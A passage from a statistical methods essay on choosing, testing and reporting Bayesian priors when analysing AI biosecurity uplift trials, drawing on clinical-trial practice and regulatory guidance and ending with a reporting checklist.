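The same holds across many trials. Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results*, reanalysed 113 statistically non-significant outcomes that leading medical journals had published as ratios. The probability that the treatment beat the control was above 90% for 23 outcomes with vague priors and for 20 with a strongly sceptical prior. But that sceptical prior, which puts 95% of its probability on ratios between 0.41 and 2.42, would get 70% of the weight in the core-workflow estimate. Efthimiou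 and colleagues also warn that vague priors are rarely the best choice, and that ignoring outside information can worsen estimates most when the new data are limited.

A large trial can give a sound estimate even with a prior on an absurd scale. *Is convalescent plasma futile in COVID-19?* reanalyses a trial with thousands of patients, using a vague prior with an SD of 10,000 on the difference in risk between the two arms. A difference in risk can't be larger than 1, so more than 99.9% of that prior lies on impossible values. The prior doesn't harm the estimate, because it is flat across the possible values. But if it were used as the alternative in a Bayes factor, even a result that just reached statistical significance would look like overwhelming evidence for no effect.

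### Where a vague prior goes wrong

Suppose that three of the 77 people with AI had completed the core workflow and none of the 76 without it. If we take the total of three completions as given and calculate how probable this split is at each effect size, the posterior probability that AI multiplied the odds of success by ten or more is about 5% with a prior SD of 1 and about 79% with an SD of 5. The data show that very negative effects are unlikely but put no upper limit on the odds ratio. Only the prior can limit it, and an SD of 5 hardly does. The 79% therefore reflects the choice of prior and is not a finding about AI's effect.

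When an analysis pools several tasks, the prior on the variation between tasks needs the most care, as the five Active Site tasks showed. Medical researchers who pool trials often treat this prior differently from the prior on the average effect. *Tumor-Treating Fields Plus Temozolomide Versus Temozolomide Alone in Newly Diagnosed Glioblastoma* uses vague priors for the overall effect and an informative one for the variation between studies. *Routine versus deferred percutaneous coronary intervention*, which pools a small number of heart trials, gives the log risk ratio a prior with an SD of 2 and the between-trial SD a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5. It then repeats the analysis with three wider priors on the variation. This approach also makes sense for pooled uplift tasks.

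### Whether "no uplift" needs a predicted size

Dienes (2021), in *Obtaining evidence for no effect*, argues that to get evidence that an effect doesn't exist, we need to know how big it would be if it did. This applies directly to uplift, because the two arms of a trial should do about equally well whether AI makes no difference or a difference too small for the trial to detect. A result near zero therefore counts against a theory only if the theory made that result improbable, and we can't judge that without knowing what effect sizes the theory predicts. Dienes adds that switching methods doesn't remove this requirement, because power calculations, equivalence tests and Bayes factors all need a relevant effect size.

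A researcher can simply publish an estimate with a narrow interval and let readers interpret it. Replication Index's *Bayes-Factors in Favor of the Nil-Hypothesis are Meaningless* (2019), a post on a psychology blog, goes further, calling evidence for an effect of exactly zero an illusion and arguing that researchers can test only a region of values around zero.

If a huge trial gave an interval for the risk ratio of 0.95 to 1.08, readers worried about a doubling or a 20% increase could rule it out without agreeing on a threat model, and the researchers wouldn't need one either. So the reply is right about publishing the estimate, but each reader still has to decide how large an increase would matter. Someone who thinks a 5% increase would be serious couldn't conclude from this trial that there is no uplift worth worrying about.

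The bigger difficulty is that uplift trials rarely produce narrow intervals. If both arms completed the core workflow 6.6% of the time, a trial would need about 215 people per arm to bring the upper end of the 95% interval down to a doubling of the success rate, and about 3,200 per arm to bring it down to a 20% increase. Replication Index makes the same point about small samples in psychology, where the range of plausible effects is often too wide to show whether an effect is negligible.

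The confidence interval for the core workflow's odds ratio runs from 0.20 to 3.0. Under Dienes's rules for intervals, a reader who cares only about a quadrupling of the odds can rule it out, because the whole interval lies below 4. A reader who cares about a doubling has to suspend judgement, because the interval includes values on both sides of 2.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a way to set the threshold for a negligible effect without deciding how large an effect matters. Under this method, an effect counts as absent if it is too small for the original study to have detected. This is a fair way to judge whether a replication has undermined an earlier claim, but a poor way to judge risk, because the threshold should depend on the harm rather than the earlier study's sample size. The Los Alamos pilot had five people in each arm, so a statistically significant result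 would have needed a gap of at least four people. If that pilot set the threshold, a very large uplift in a later trial could still count as absent.

### Reporting a range of thresholds

Suspending judgement wastes information, since an effect near the edge of an interval is much less probable than one near the middle. An analyst can instead report the posterior probability that uplift exceeds each of several thresholds. A plot of these probabilities against the threshold is a *threshold-exceedance curve*. Each reader can then look up the probability for the threshold that their own threat model implies.

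If the posterior for the log odds ratio is normal with mean *m* and standard deviation *v*, then:

probability that the effect exceeds *t* = 1 − Φ((*t* − *m*)/*v*)

At the core workflow's baseline success rate of 6.6%, doubling the rate corresponds to a log odds ratio of 0.77. The weak prior gives a posterior mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.57. Doubling is therefore (0.77 + 0.17)/0.57 ≈ 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability that AI assistance more than doubles the success rate is about 5%.

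| AI multiplies the success rate by at least | Very wide prior (mean 0, SD 5) | Weak prior (mean 0, SD 1) | Forecasts, halved and widened (mean 0.5, SD 1) | Forecasts at face value (mean 1, SD 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any uplift) | 36% | 38% | 49% | 92% |
| 1.2 | 26% | 26% | 36% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 14% | 21% | 62% |
| 2 | 7% | 5% | 9% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% | 5% |

(These figures use the normal approximation and hold the baseline at 6.6%. With a baseline of 12%, the 5% for a doubling becomes 4%. Software that draws samples from the posterior can calculate the ratio separately for each draw, which allows for uncertainty in the baseline.)

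The very wide and weak priors give similar probabilities of a doubling after the trial, 7% and 5%, although they started at 44% and 22%. Someone who has no reason to expect help rather than hindrance can therefore use either. But both priors are centred on zero, so comparing them tests only the effect of width. The close agreement is also partly luck, because the trial's estimate is below zero. The weak prior pulls the estimate up towards zero but also narrows the posterior, and the two changes nearly cancel at the upper end. If the estimate had been equally far above zero, the probabilities of a doubling would have been 22% and 15%.

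Using the forecasts at face value as a prior shows the effect of moving the prior's centre. They are too confident to be a good prior for estimation, but they represent someone who had strong reasons to expect a large effect. The trial lowers that person's probability of a doubling from 68% to 31%, which is a substantial drop but still a worrying probability. Nine completions are too few to bring that person's estimate into line with that of someone whose prior was centred on zero.

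Whether this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Suppose one safety team would add safeguards if the chance of a threefold uplift were above 10%. It would not add them under any of the four priors. A second team would act on a 20% chance that AI raises success by a fifth, and it would act under all four. Neither team needs a better prior or a more precise threat model. A third team, which would act on a 10% chance that AI doubles success, would act only if it took the forecasts at face value, so it has a reason to find out how reliable the forecasters are.

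Medical researchers already report results like this. Efthimiou and colleagues reanalysed a trial of a drug for advanced bowel cancer that had found a statistically significant survival benefit. The drug had a 98% probability of helping at all, but an 8% probability of cutting the death rate by at least a fifth, their example of a worthwhile benefit. They also varied the prior in a stroke trial, where doctors feared that early treatment would cause bleeding in the brain. The probability that it raised that risk by at least half a percentage point was about 2% under a vague prior, 7% under a prior that reflected the doctors' fear, and 0.2% under one that favoured early treatment. A reader with any of these views would reach much the same conclusion.

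The analyst still has to choose which thresholds to report, ideally before seeing the results. *Bayesian reanalysis of early remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19 in outpatients* bases its range on nine earlier trials, whose estimated hazard ratios ran from 0.14 to 1.11, and reports equally spaced thresholds from 1 down to 0.1. *Perioperative haemodynamic therapy for major gastrointestinal surgery* recommends asking the people affected by the decision, who in that case were clinicians, patients and health economists. For uplift, those people would include the developers and regulators who act on the results.

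Those people haven't settled on a number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, describes an emerging consensus among developers on a core biosafety threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). Nine months later, Hong and colleagues still saw no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. In the meantime, a trial can be useful if it reports a table of thresholds.

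A vague prior can't extend the trial's results beyond what the trial tested. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that studies have to restrict how participants can pursue a goal, and that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule it out on the others. All the probabilities in the table concern novices, mid-2025 models and one laboratory workflow.

### What a partial threat model supports

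Many threat models are informative but imprecise. A specialist may be confident about the direction of an effect, its upper limit or its rough size, and each of these supports a different analysis.

A vague prior will do when the question is only whether AI helps or hinders. If a specialist expects AI to help but has no idea how much, the analyst doesn't have enough information for a Bayes factor against zero. The analyst can still compare "AI helps" with "AI hinders", using the two halves of a prior centred on zero. For cell culture, the data favour help by about 18 to one with a prior SD of 1 and 22 to one with an SD of 5. The vague prior does no harm here because it spreads out both hypotheses equally. For the core workflow, the data favour hindrance by 1.6 or 1.8 to one, which is very weak evidence. This comparison can't show whether the help is large enough to matter, and it leaves out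 the possibility that AI does nothing.

**A ceiling.** Suppose the specialist thinks that AI can't make a novice better than a trained technician, and that technicians would complete the core workflow half the time. Raising the success rate from 6.6% to 50% is a log odds ratio of 2.65. For estimation, the analyst can put this ceiling two standard deviations above zero, which gives a prior with mean 0 and SD 1.33. The probability that AI at least doubles the success rate is 6%, in line with the other priors centred on zero.

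If the specialist gives only a ceiling for the effect, the test is less satisfactory because its result depends on the shape of the prior. A uniform prior from zero to the ceiling of 2.65 gives a Bayes factor of 4.0 for no uplift, while a half-normal prior with a scale of half the ceiling gives 2.7. These values fall on opposite sides of Jeffreys's threshold of 3, and the specialist has given no reason to prefer either prior.

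The ceiling is often uncertain, and raising it makes evidence for no effect easier to obtain. Dienes suggests that when a result is not significant, an analyst might by default leave out uncertainty about the ceiling, to keep the standard for claiming no effect demanding. He takes one ceiling from a trial comparing two therapies for depression. The established therapy lowered symptom scores by about 13 points, so if it is the better of the two, its advantage can't exceed that. The observed advantage was 1.1 points, with a standard error of 2.55, and the Bayes factor was 0.36, just short of substantial evidence that the therapies are equivalent. In an uplift trial, the gain that novices get from a human tutor could set the ceiling.

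A specialist might say that AI would multiply novices' success by about two, and certainly by more than 1.5 and less than five. Those limits correspond to log odds ratios of 0.44 and 1.94. Using them as scales for a half-normal prior gives Bayes factors for no uplift of 1.4 and 3.8, respectively. The core-workflow data therefore count against the specialist's theory, but the evidence could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. That answer is usable, and a scale of 5 would have obscured it by giving a single Bayes factor of 9.5.

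### When experts disagree about which actors matter

Some disagreements about threat models concern who the attacker is, not how much uplift matters. For example, biosecurity researchers dispute whether trials should study novices at all.

Those who prefer to study experts argue that skilled people will benefit from a better model first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If so, experts will have had uplift for some time before a trial finds it among novices, and a policy that waits for novice uplift will react too late. They also point out that people with scientific training worked on the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and that the FBI concluded a US biodefence scientist carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

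The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would want to cause mass harm. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the some 200,000 with biology doctorates. The two groups would then contribute equally to the expected number of successful attacks if an expert were 1,500 times as likely as a novice to succeed. The risk AI adds also depends on how much it helps each group. If it raised experts' chances by 50% and novices' by 20%, it would add the same risk from each group if experts were 600 times as likely as novices to succeed without AI. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that intent is equally common in both groups and that all attacks do the same damage. But it shows that the dispute depends mainly on the ratio between the groups' chances of success in the real world,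 which no trial in a ready-equipped laboratory measures.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a wider range of actors. People with some university biology may gain more than novices, while specialists probably gain more in speed and breadth than in new abilities. State programmes may gain little in relative terms, but a small gain could matter more in their hands. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each group.

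A table of thresholds settles only part of this dispute. It lets two readers who agree that novices matter apply different thresholds to the same column of probabilities, but a reader who worries about experts needs the effect on experts, which the Active Site trial didn't measure. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on cell culture (P = 0.27), but 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so they were mostly comparing novices with slightly more experienced novices.

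To apply the novices' result to experts, an analyst needs a prior for how the two groups differ. With the weak prior, the probability that AI at least doubled the novices' odds of completing the core workflow is 6%. Suppose the difference between the experts' and novices' log odds ratios has an SD of 0.7, which allows the experts' odds ratio to be up to about four times higher or lower. The probability that AI at least doubles experts' odds is then 17%. If the analyst also expects experts to gain more, and shifts the centre up by 0.5, the probability rises to 34%. These numbers are illustrative, but the trial provides almost no evidence for choosing between the assumptions behind them. Making the prior vaguer would only hide the lack of evidence about experts.

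### Choosing in practice

| Situation | Will a vague prior do? | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating an effect, where a weak prior would get under 10% of the weight | Yes, on a sensible scale | Report the interval and the probability of exceeding each threshold |
| Estimating an effect from few successes | Not on its own | Use a weak prior, and show the thresholds under priors with different centres |
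| Almost no successes without AI | No | Report success rates or the difference between them, not a ratio |
| Pooling several tasks | For the average effect only | Justify the prior on variation between tasks |
| Comparing "AI helps" with "AI hinders" | Yes, if centred on zero | State that this doesn't test "no uplift" |
| Testing "no uplift" against a theory | No | Get at least an order of magnitude from the specialist |
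| Applying the result to a different kind of actor | No | Set a prior for the difference between the groups, or run another trial |

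## Checking how far the conclusion depends on the prior, and reporting it

Analysts can reasonably disagree about which prior to use, so a *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation under other defensible priors to see whether the conclusion holds. The analyst should first write down the exact conclusion, because changing the prior can affect some results much more than others. Suppose the conclusion for the core workflow is that AI probably didn't double the novices' success rate. Under the weak prior, the probability of a doubling is about 5%.

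### Varying the centre, width and shape

The next table changes one feature of that prior at a time.

| Prior on the log odds ratio | Probability that AI helped | Probability that AI at least doubled the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, SD 1 | 38% | 5% |
| Centre raised to 1 | 61% | 14% |
| Centre lowered to −0.5 | 28% | 3% |
| SD halved to 0.5 | 42% | 2% |
| SD doubled to 2 | 37% | 6% |
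| Heavier tails (Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 1) | 38% | 5% |
| Flat from −1.73 to 1.73, which also has an SD of 1 | 36% | 7% |

The conclusion here depends most on the prior's centre and hardly at all on its shape. An analyst who varied only the prior's width would overestimate how robust the result is.

The analyst can also work out how far the prior would have to move to change the decision. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists such "tipping point" analyses among the topics for the agency's future guidance. With the SD kept at 1, the probability of a doubling reaches 10% only when the prior's centre reaches 0.64 (an odds ratio of 1.9), and 20% only when it reaches 1.4 (an odds ratio of about 4). A safety team that would act on a 10% chance should ask whether anyone had good reason to expect AI to nearly double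 the odds. The surveyed forecasters expected more than that, so this team can't treat the question as settled.

### Varying the between-task prior separately

When an analysis pools several tasks, the prior on the variation between tasks needs its own check. In the simplified five-task analysis, widening that prior fourfold raised the upper end of the interval for a new task's odds ratio from 2.4 to 3.5. With the between-task standard deviation (SD) fixed at 0.25, widening the prior on the average effect fourfold, from an SD of 0.5 to 2, raised the upper end only from 2.5 to 2.7. An analyst who varied only the prior on the average effect would therefore report an upper limit that looks more stable than it is.

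Varying the model is a different check from varying the prior. A model specifies which quantities exist and how they produce the data, for example whether people differ in skill, while a prior specifies which values of those quantities are plausible. Hong and colleagues' comparison of four models therefore doesn't show how the results would change under other priors. Two of the models have no between-task standard deviation, so fitting them can't test the prior on it.

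### Comparing the prior with the posterior

If the posterior for some quantity looks much like its prior, the data taught the analyst little about it. The between-task standard deviation in the five-task analysis is a good example:

| Scale of the half-normal prior | Median before the trial | Median after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The results from the five tasks are evidence only against large between-task variation, so they shift the widest prior a lot and the narrowest barely at all. An analyst who used a prior with a scale of 0.25 and reported a between-task standard deviation of 0.14 as a finding would mostly be restating the prior.

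For the effect itself, it helps to express the prior as an *effective sample size*, the number of participants it counts as. At the observed success rates, the weak prior counts as about 73 novices for the core workflow and 17 for cell culture. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) recommends calculating effective sample size over the whole plausible range of outcomes. At the success rates the Active Site researchers had planned for, the same prior would have counted as only about 21 novices in the core workflow, so an analyst who used only those rates would have greatly underestimated its influence.

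The analyst should also check for *prior-data conflict*, which occurs when the results would be surprising if the prior were right. For example, with the overconfident baseline prior centred on 18.8%, the control arm's observed log odds were about 2.3 standard deviations below the prior's centre, allowing for uncertainty in both the prior and the data. A gap that large is a clear reason to revisit the baseline prior before interpreting the effect.

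### Simulating how often the analysis would mislead

Before the trial, the analyst can calculate how often the planned analysis would lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer will report "no material uplift" whenever the posterior probability of a doubling is below 10%. Suppose also that the trial has as many people as the Active Site trial, and that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI. The next table gives the probability of that report, found by adding the probabilities of every pair of results that would lead to it.

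| Prior used in the analysis | If AI has no effect | If AI doubles the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, SD 1 | 56% | 15% |
| Mean 0, SD 0.5 | 86% | 41% |

(The posteriors use the normal approximation.)

The narrower prior makes a correct report more likely when AI has no effect, but with it the trial would miss a true doubling about two times in five. Readers could not learn this from the trial's results, so the calculation belongs in the plan.

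The FDA distinguishes the *analysis prior*, which the analyst will use on the real data, from the *design prior*, which describes the effects to simulate. With a design prior that gives equal probability to no effect and to a doubling, about one in five reports of "no material uplift" would be wrong under the first analysis prior and about one in three under the second. The FDA recommends trying several design priors, including pessimistic ones, which for a misuse trial are those in which AI helps a great deal.

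### Robustness regions

A Bayes factor needs a different kind of sensitivity analysis, because its value keeps changing as the prior widens. A *robustness region* is the range of prior scales over which the conclusion stays the same. Under Jeffreys's thresholds, the conclusion can be substantial evidence for uplift, substantial evidence for no uplift, or neither.

| Scale of the half-normal prior | As an odds ratio | Bayes factor for no uplift, core workflow |
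|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 5.8 |
| 5.3 | 200 | 10 |

The factor reaches 3 only when the scale is about 1.5 or more, which corresponds to an odds ratio near 4.5. The core-workflow result is therefore evidence against very large uplift but tells us little about moderate uplift. The forecasters' odds ratio of 2.7 is well within the inconclusive range, and the odds ratio of 4.16 from the computer-based study of novices gives a factor of only 2.9.

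The edge of the region is uncertain. If one more person in the AI arm had finished, both arms would have had five finishers, and the factor would have reached 3 only for odds ratios above about 6.

For cell culture, the Bayes factor for uplift peaks at about 2.9, at a scale near 0.5, so no scale for a half-normal prior produces substantial evidence of uplift (a Bayes factor above 3). The Bayes factor for *no* uplift passes 3 only at scales above 8.5, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 5,000, and nobody has predicted an effect that large. The verdict of "neither" is therefore very robust to the choice of scale.

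A larger study can produce a much more useful region. Dienes and Mclatchie analyse the actual replication of the cold-pack experiment, which had 861 people. The log odds ratio was −0.26, slightly in the wrong direction, with a standard error of 0.14. With the prior scaled to the original finding, the Bayes factor is 0.04, or about 25 to one in favour of no effect. By the half-normal formula, the evidence for no effect stays substantial for any scale above about 0.13 (an odds ratio of 1.14), so it counts against moderate effects as well as large ones.

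A report should show the region beside the range of scales that people actually defend. Dienes and Mclatchie also recalculate their examples with a differently shaped prior and a different model of the data, and reach similar conclusions. A region calculated for one shape and one data model doesn't cover those changes.

### Sceptical and enthusiastic priors

In clinical trials, a *sceptical prior* represents someone who doubts that a treatment has a large effect, and an *enthusiastic prior* represents someone who expects it to work. The results should convince the sceptic if a trial stops early because the drug seems to work, and the enthusiast if it stops early because the drug seems useless. The FDA describes both uses, and says that a sceptical prior may also suit a drug when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed, though such priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

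For the core workflow, suppose the sceptic's prior on the log odds ratio has a mean of 0 and the enthusiast's has a mean of 1.0, the forecasters' value. If both priors have an SD of 0.61, the sceptic sees only a 5% chance of an effect as large as the enthusiast expects, and the enthusiast sees a 5% chance that AI doesn't help.

| | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Enthusiast before | Enthusiast after |
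|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI helped | 50% | 41% | 95% | 84% |
| Probability that AI at least doubled the success rate | 10% | 3% | 65% | 25% |

The trial leaves the enthusiast much less confident of a doubling but not convinced that AI is no help. For cell culture, the data raise the sceptic's probability that AI helped from 50% to 93%, which is close to convincing someone who doubted any benefit.

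A sceptical prior makes it harder for a drug company to show an effect, which is usually what the company hopes to do. A developer running a misuse trial usually hopes to show little or no effect, so an analyst who copies a sceptical prior from medicine because it sounds strict would make the developer's task easier. The demanding test for such a developer is the "enthusiastic" prior, which expects large uplift.

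### Whether the prior should lean towards danger

Missing a real uplift could do far more harm than a false alarm. One could therefore argue that safety analysts should centre their prior on a large effect, even if the evidence suggests a smaller one.

The reply is that the prior should describe what people believe, and caution should be expressed in how heavily each kind of error is weighted. The FDA mentions a version of this approach for drugs, which assigns a number, called a *loss*, to each kind of error and chooses the rule with the smallest expected loss.

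Suppose adding safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit, through delay and refusals of legitimate questions. Releasing the model without them causes a loss of 30 units if AI doubles novices' success at the core workflow, and no loss otherwise. With the weak prior, the probability of a doubling is 5%, so the expected loss without safeguards is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 units. This is more than 1 unit, so the developer should add safeguards even though it thinks a doubling is very unlikely. If adding unneeded safeguards were as bad as omitting needed ones, the developer should add them only if the probability of a doubling exceeded 50%.

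If the developer shifted the prior towards danger by moving its centre from 0 to 1, the probability of a doubling would rise to 14%. In this decision, that is equivalent to keeping the original prior and raising the loss for a missed doubling from 30 units to about 85, or 2.8-fold. The same shift in the cell-culture analysis raises the probability of an odds ratio above 2.15 from 22% to 33%, which is equivalent to a 1.5-fold increase in the loss. The two increases differ even though nobody decided that a mistake about one task should count for more than a mistake about the other. A regulator who assigns different losses to errors also couldn't use the resulting probabilities without first undoing the shift.

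Many readers see only the estimate and never do a decision calculation, so an unadjusted "5%" may reassure them too much. An analyst can deal with this without tilting the prior toward danger, by printing the estimate alongside the probability at which action would be justified. Evidence that points to danger, such as a newer model or participants who used the old model badly, does belong in the prior because it changes what people should expect.

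### When a developer chooses its own prior

A developer with a stake in the answer can change it greatly through the choice of prior. From the same nine completions, the probability that AI doubled success at the core workflow is about 0.2% with a normal prior of mean 0 and SD 0.3, and 31% with a prior that takes the forecasts at face value. The developer could describe the first prior as sceptical, or even as weakly informative, since it excludes only odds ratios outside about 0.56 to 1.8. But under that prior the probability of a doubling was only 0.5% before the trial began, so the reassuring result comes mostly from the prior.

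Sander Greenland, an emeritus professor of epidemiology and statistics at UCLA, told Undark that medicine has no standard definition of a "weakly informative" prior. He said he has reviewed studies whose supposedly weak priors pushed the results heavily towards one outcome (*Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs*, 2026).

Gelman answered a similar worry on his blog from Jon Baron, who feared that optimistic researchers would use priors to make social programmes look effective. Gelman replied that researchers should leave a "paper trail" for every modelling decision, including the prior, so that readers can dispute it. He added that leaving the prior out doesn't remove the assumptions. In his example, a study in Jamaica found that an early childhood programme raised later earnings by 42%, with an interval he simplified to 2–82%. With a flat prior, the estimate stays at 42%. Even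 a prior deliberately biased in the programme's favour, with mean 20% and SD 10%, would lower it to about 24%.

Baron doubted that readers would notice a biased prior, and disclosing a prior helps only if somebody checks it. He also asked about a wishful researcher who starts with a prior of 30% and then gets a result of 25%, which appears to confirm the prior. Gelman answered that other researchers have to challenge the evidence behind the 30%.

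Preregistering a prior prevents researchers from choosing it after seeing the results. Hong and colleagues registered the Active Site trial before participants started, and registered the statistical plan later, before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. They also lowered the virus yield that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure after the trial ended but before unblinding, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour one arm. Their pooled Bayesian model came later still, so the registrations don't show that they chose its priors before seeing the results.

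A developer can preregister a biased prior, so someone outside the company needs to review it before unblinding. In the Active Site trial, two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, and Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. A developer studying its own model could go further and ask independent specialists to set the prior, then publish the counts so that anyone can redo the analysis with a different one. Reviewers also need the power to reject a prior. Greenland warns that the FDA has a record of making exceptions to its own guidelines.

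### What drug regulators recommend

The FDA's January 2026 document is a draft marked "not for implementation", and its recommendations are not binding. The agency asked for comments within 60 days and appears not to have issued a final version as of early October 2026. It issued guidance on Bayesian methods for medical devices in 2010 and in 2022 promised guidance for the drug industry, according to Undark.

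Under the draft, a company should specify and justify the whole prior in the trial protocol, measure its influence, and plan analyses with a range of reasonable alternative priors. If the prior uses outside evidence, the company should look for conflicting evidence, list the sources it excluded and explain why. The FDA wants to see all this early enough to comment before the trial begins.

One option in the draft is to set the standard for success so that a drug with no effect would pass at most 2.5% of the time. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, says this "does not sound encouraging" because mixing Bayesian and frequentist methods can cause confusion. The FDA itself says the option may not suit trials that borrow outside information. It also suits misuse trials poorly, because it limits false alarms when missing a real uplift is the more dangerous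 error.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, thought companies might find the expectations for priors, documentation and sensitivity analysis too burdensome, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. That objection is weaker for an uplift trial, because most of the extra work is running the same code a few more times.

European guidance is further off. The EMA plans to publish a draft for consultation in September 2027 and a final version in June 2028. The EMA paper mostly lists questions, including which sensitivity analyses to require. It also raises a problem that will matter if uplift trials become regular. If several trials use the same outside evidence in their priors and someone later pools their posteriors, that evidence is counted several times. Publishing each trial's raw counts avoids this.

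None of these documents was written for AI, but their requirements carry over easily.

### A reporting checklist

A report of a Bayesian uplift analysis should include:

1. **The question.** State whether the analysis estimates an effect or tests a theory, and give the scale and the comparison group.
2. **Every prior, in numbers.** Give the centre, width and shape for the baseline, the effect and any variation between tasks, people or graders, along with the success rates they imply.
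3. **The reasons.** Explain where each number came from, which sources the analyst rejected, who made the choices and when.
4. **The decision rule.** Give the smallest uplift that matters and the probability that would trigger action, both fixed before unblinding.
5. **The data.** Publish the counts in each arm, or the individual scores, so that readers can use their own priors.
6. **The prior's influence.** Show the prior and posterior together, with the prior's effective sample size and any conflict with the data.
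7. **Other priors.** Report the results with different centres, widths and shapes, and vary the between-task prior separately. Add the tipping point for a decision or the robustness region for a Bayes factor.
8. **Error rates.** Report how often the planned rule would miss a material uplift.
9. **Code and changes.** Provide the code, software versions, random seeds and checks that the sampling worked, and explain every departure from the plan.

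### Signs of trouble

- The report calls its priors "weakly informative" or "sceptical" but gives no numbers.
- The probability of material uplift was already tiny before the trial, or hardly changed afterwards.
- The sensitivity analysis varies only the prior's width, or compares several models under a single set of priors.
- A claim of no uplift rests on a Bayes factor whose scale is a software default, or lies far above anything a specialist predicted.
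- The developer tested a reassuring result against a sceptical prior but never against one that expects large uplift.
- Every outside source behind the prior points in the direction the developer would prefer.
- The analyst changed the prior after unblinding and doesn't report the result under the original one.
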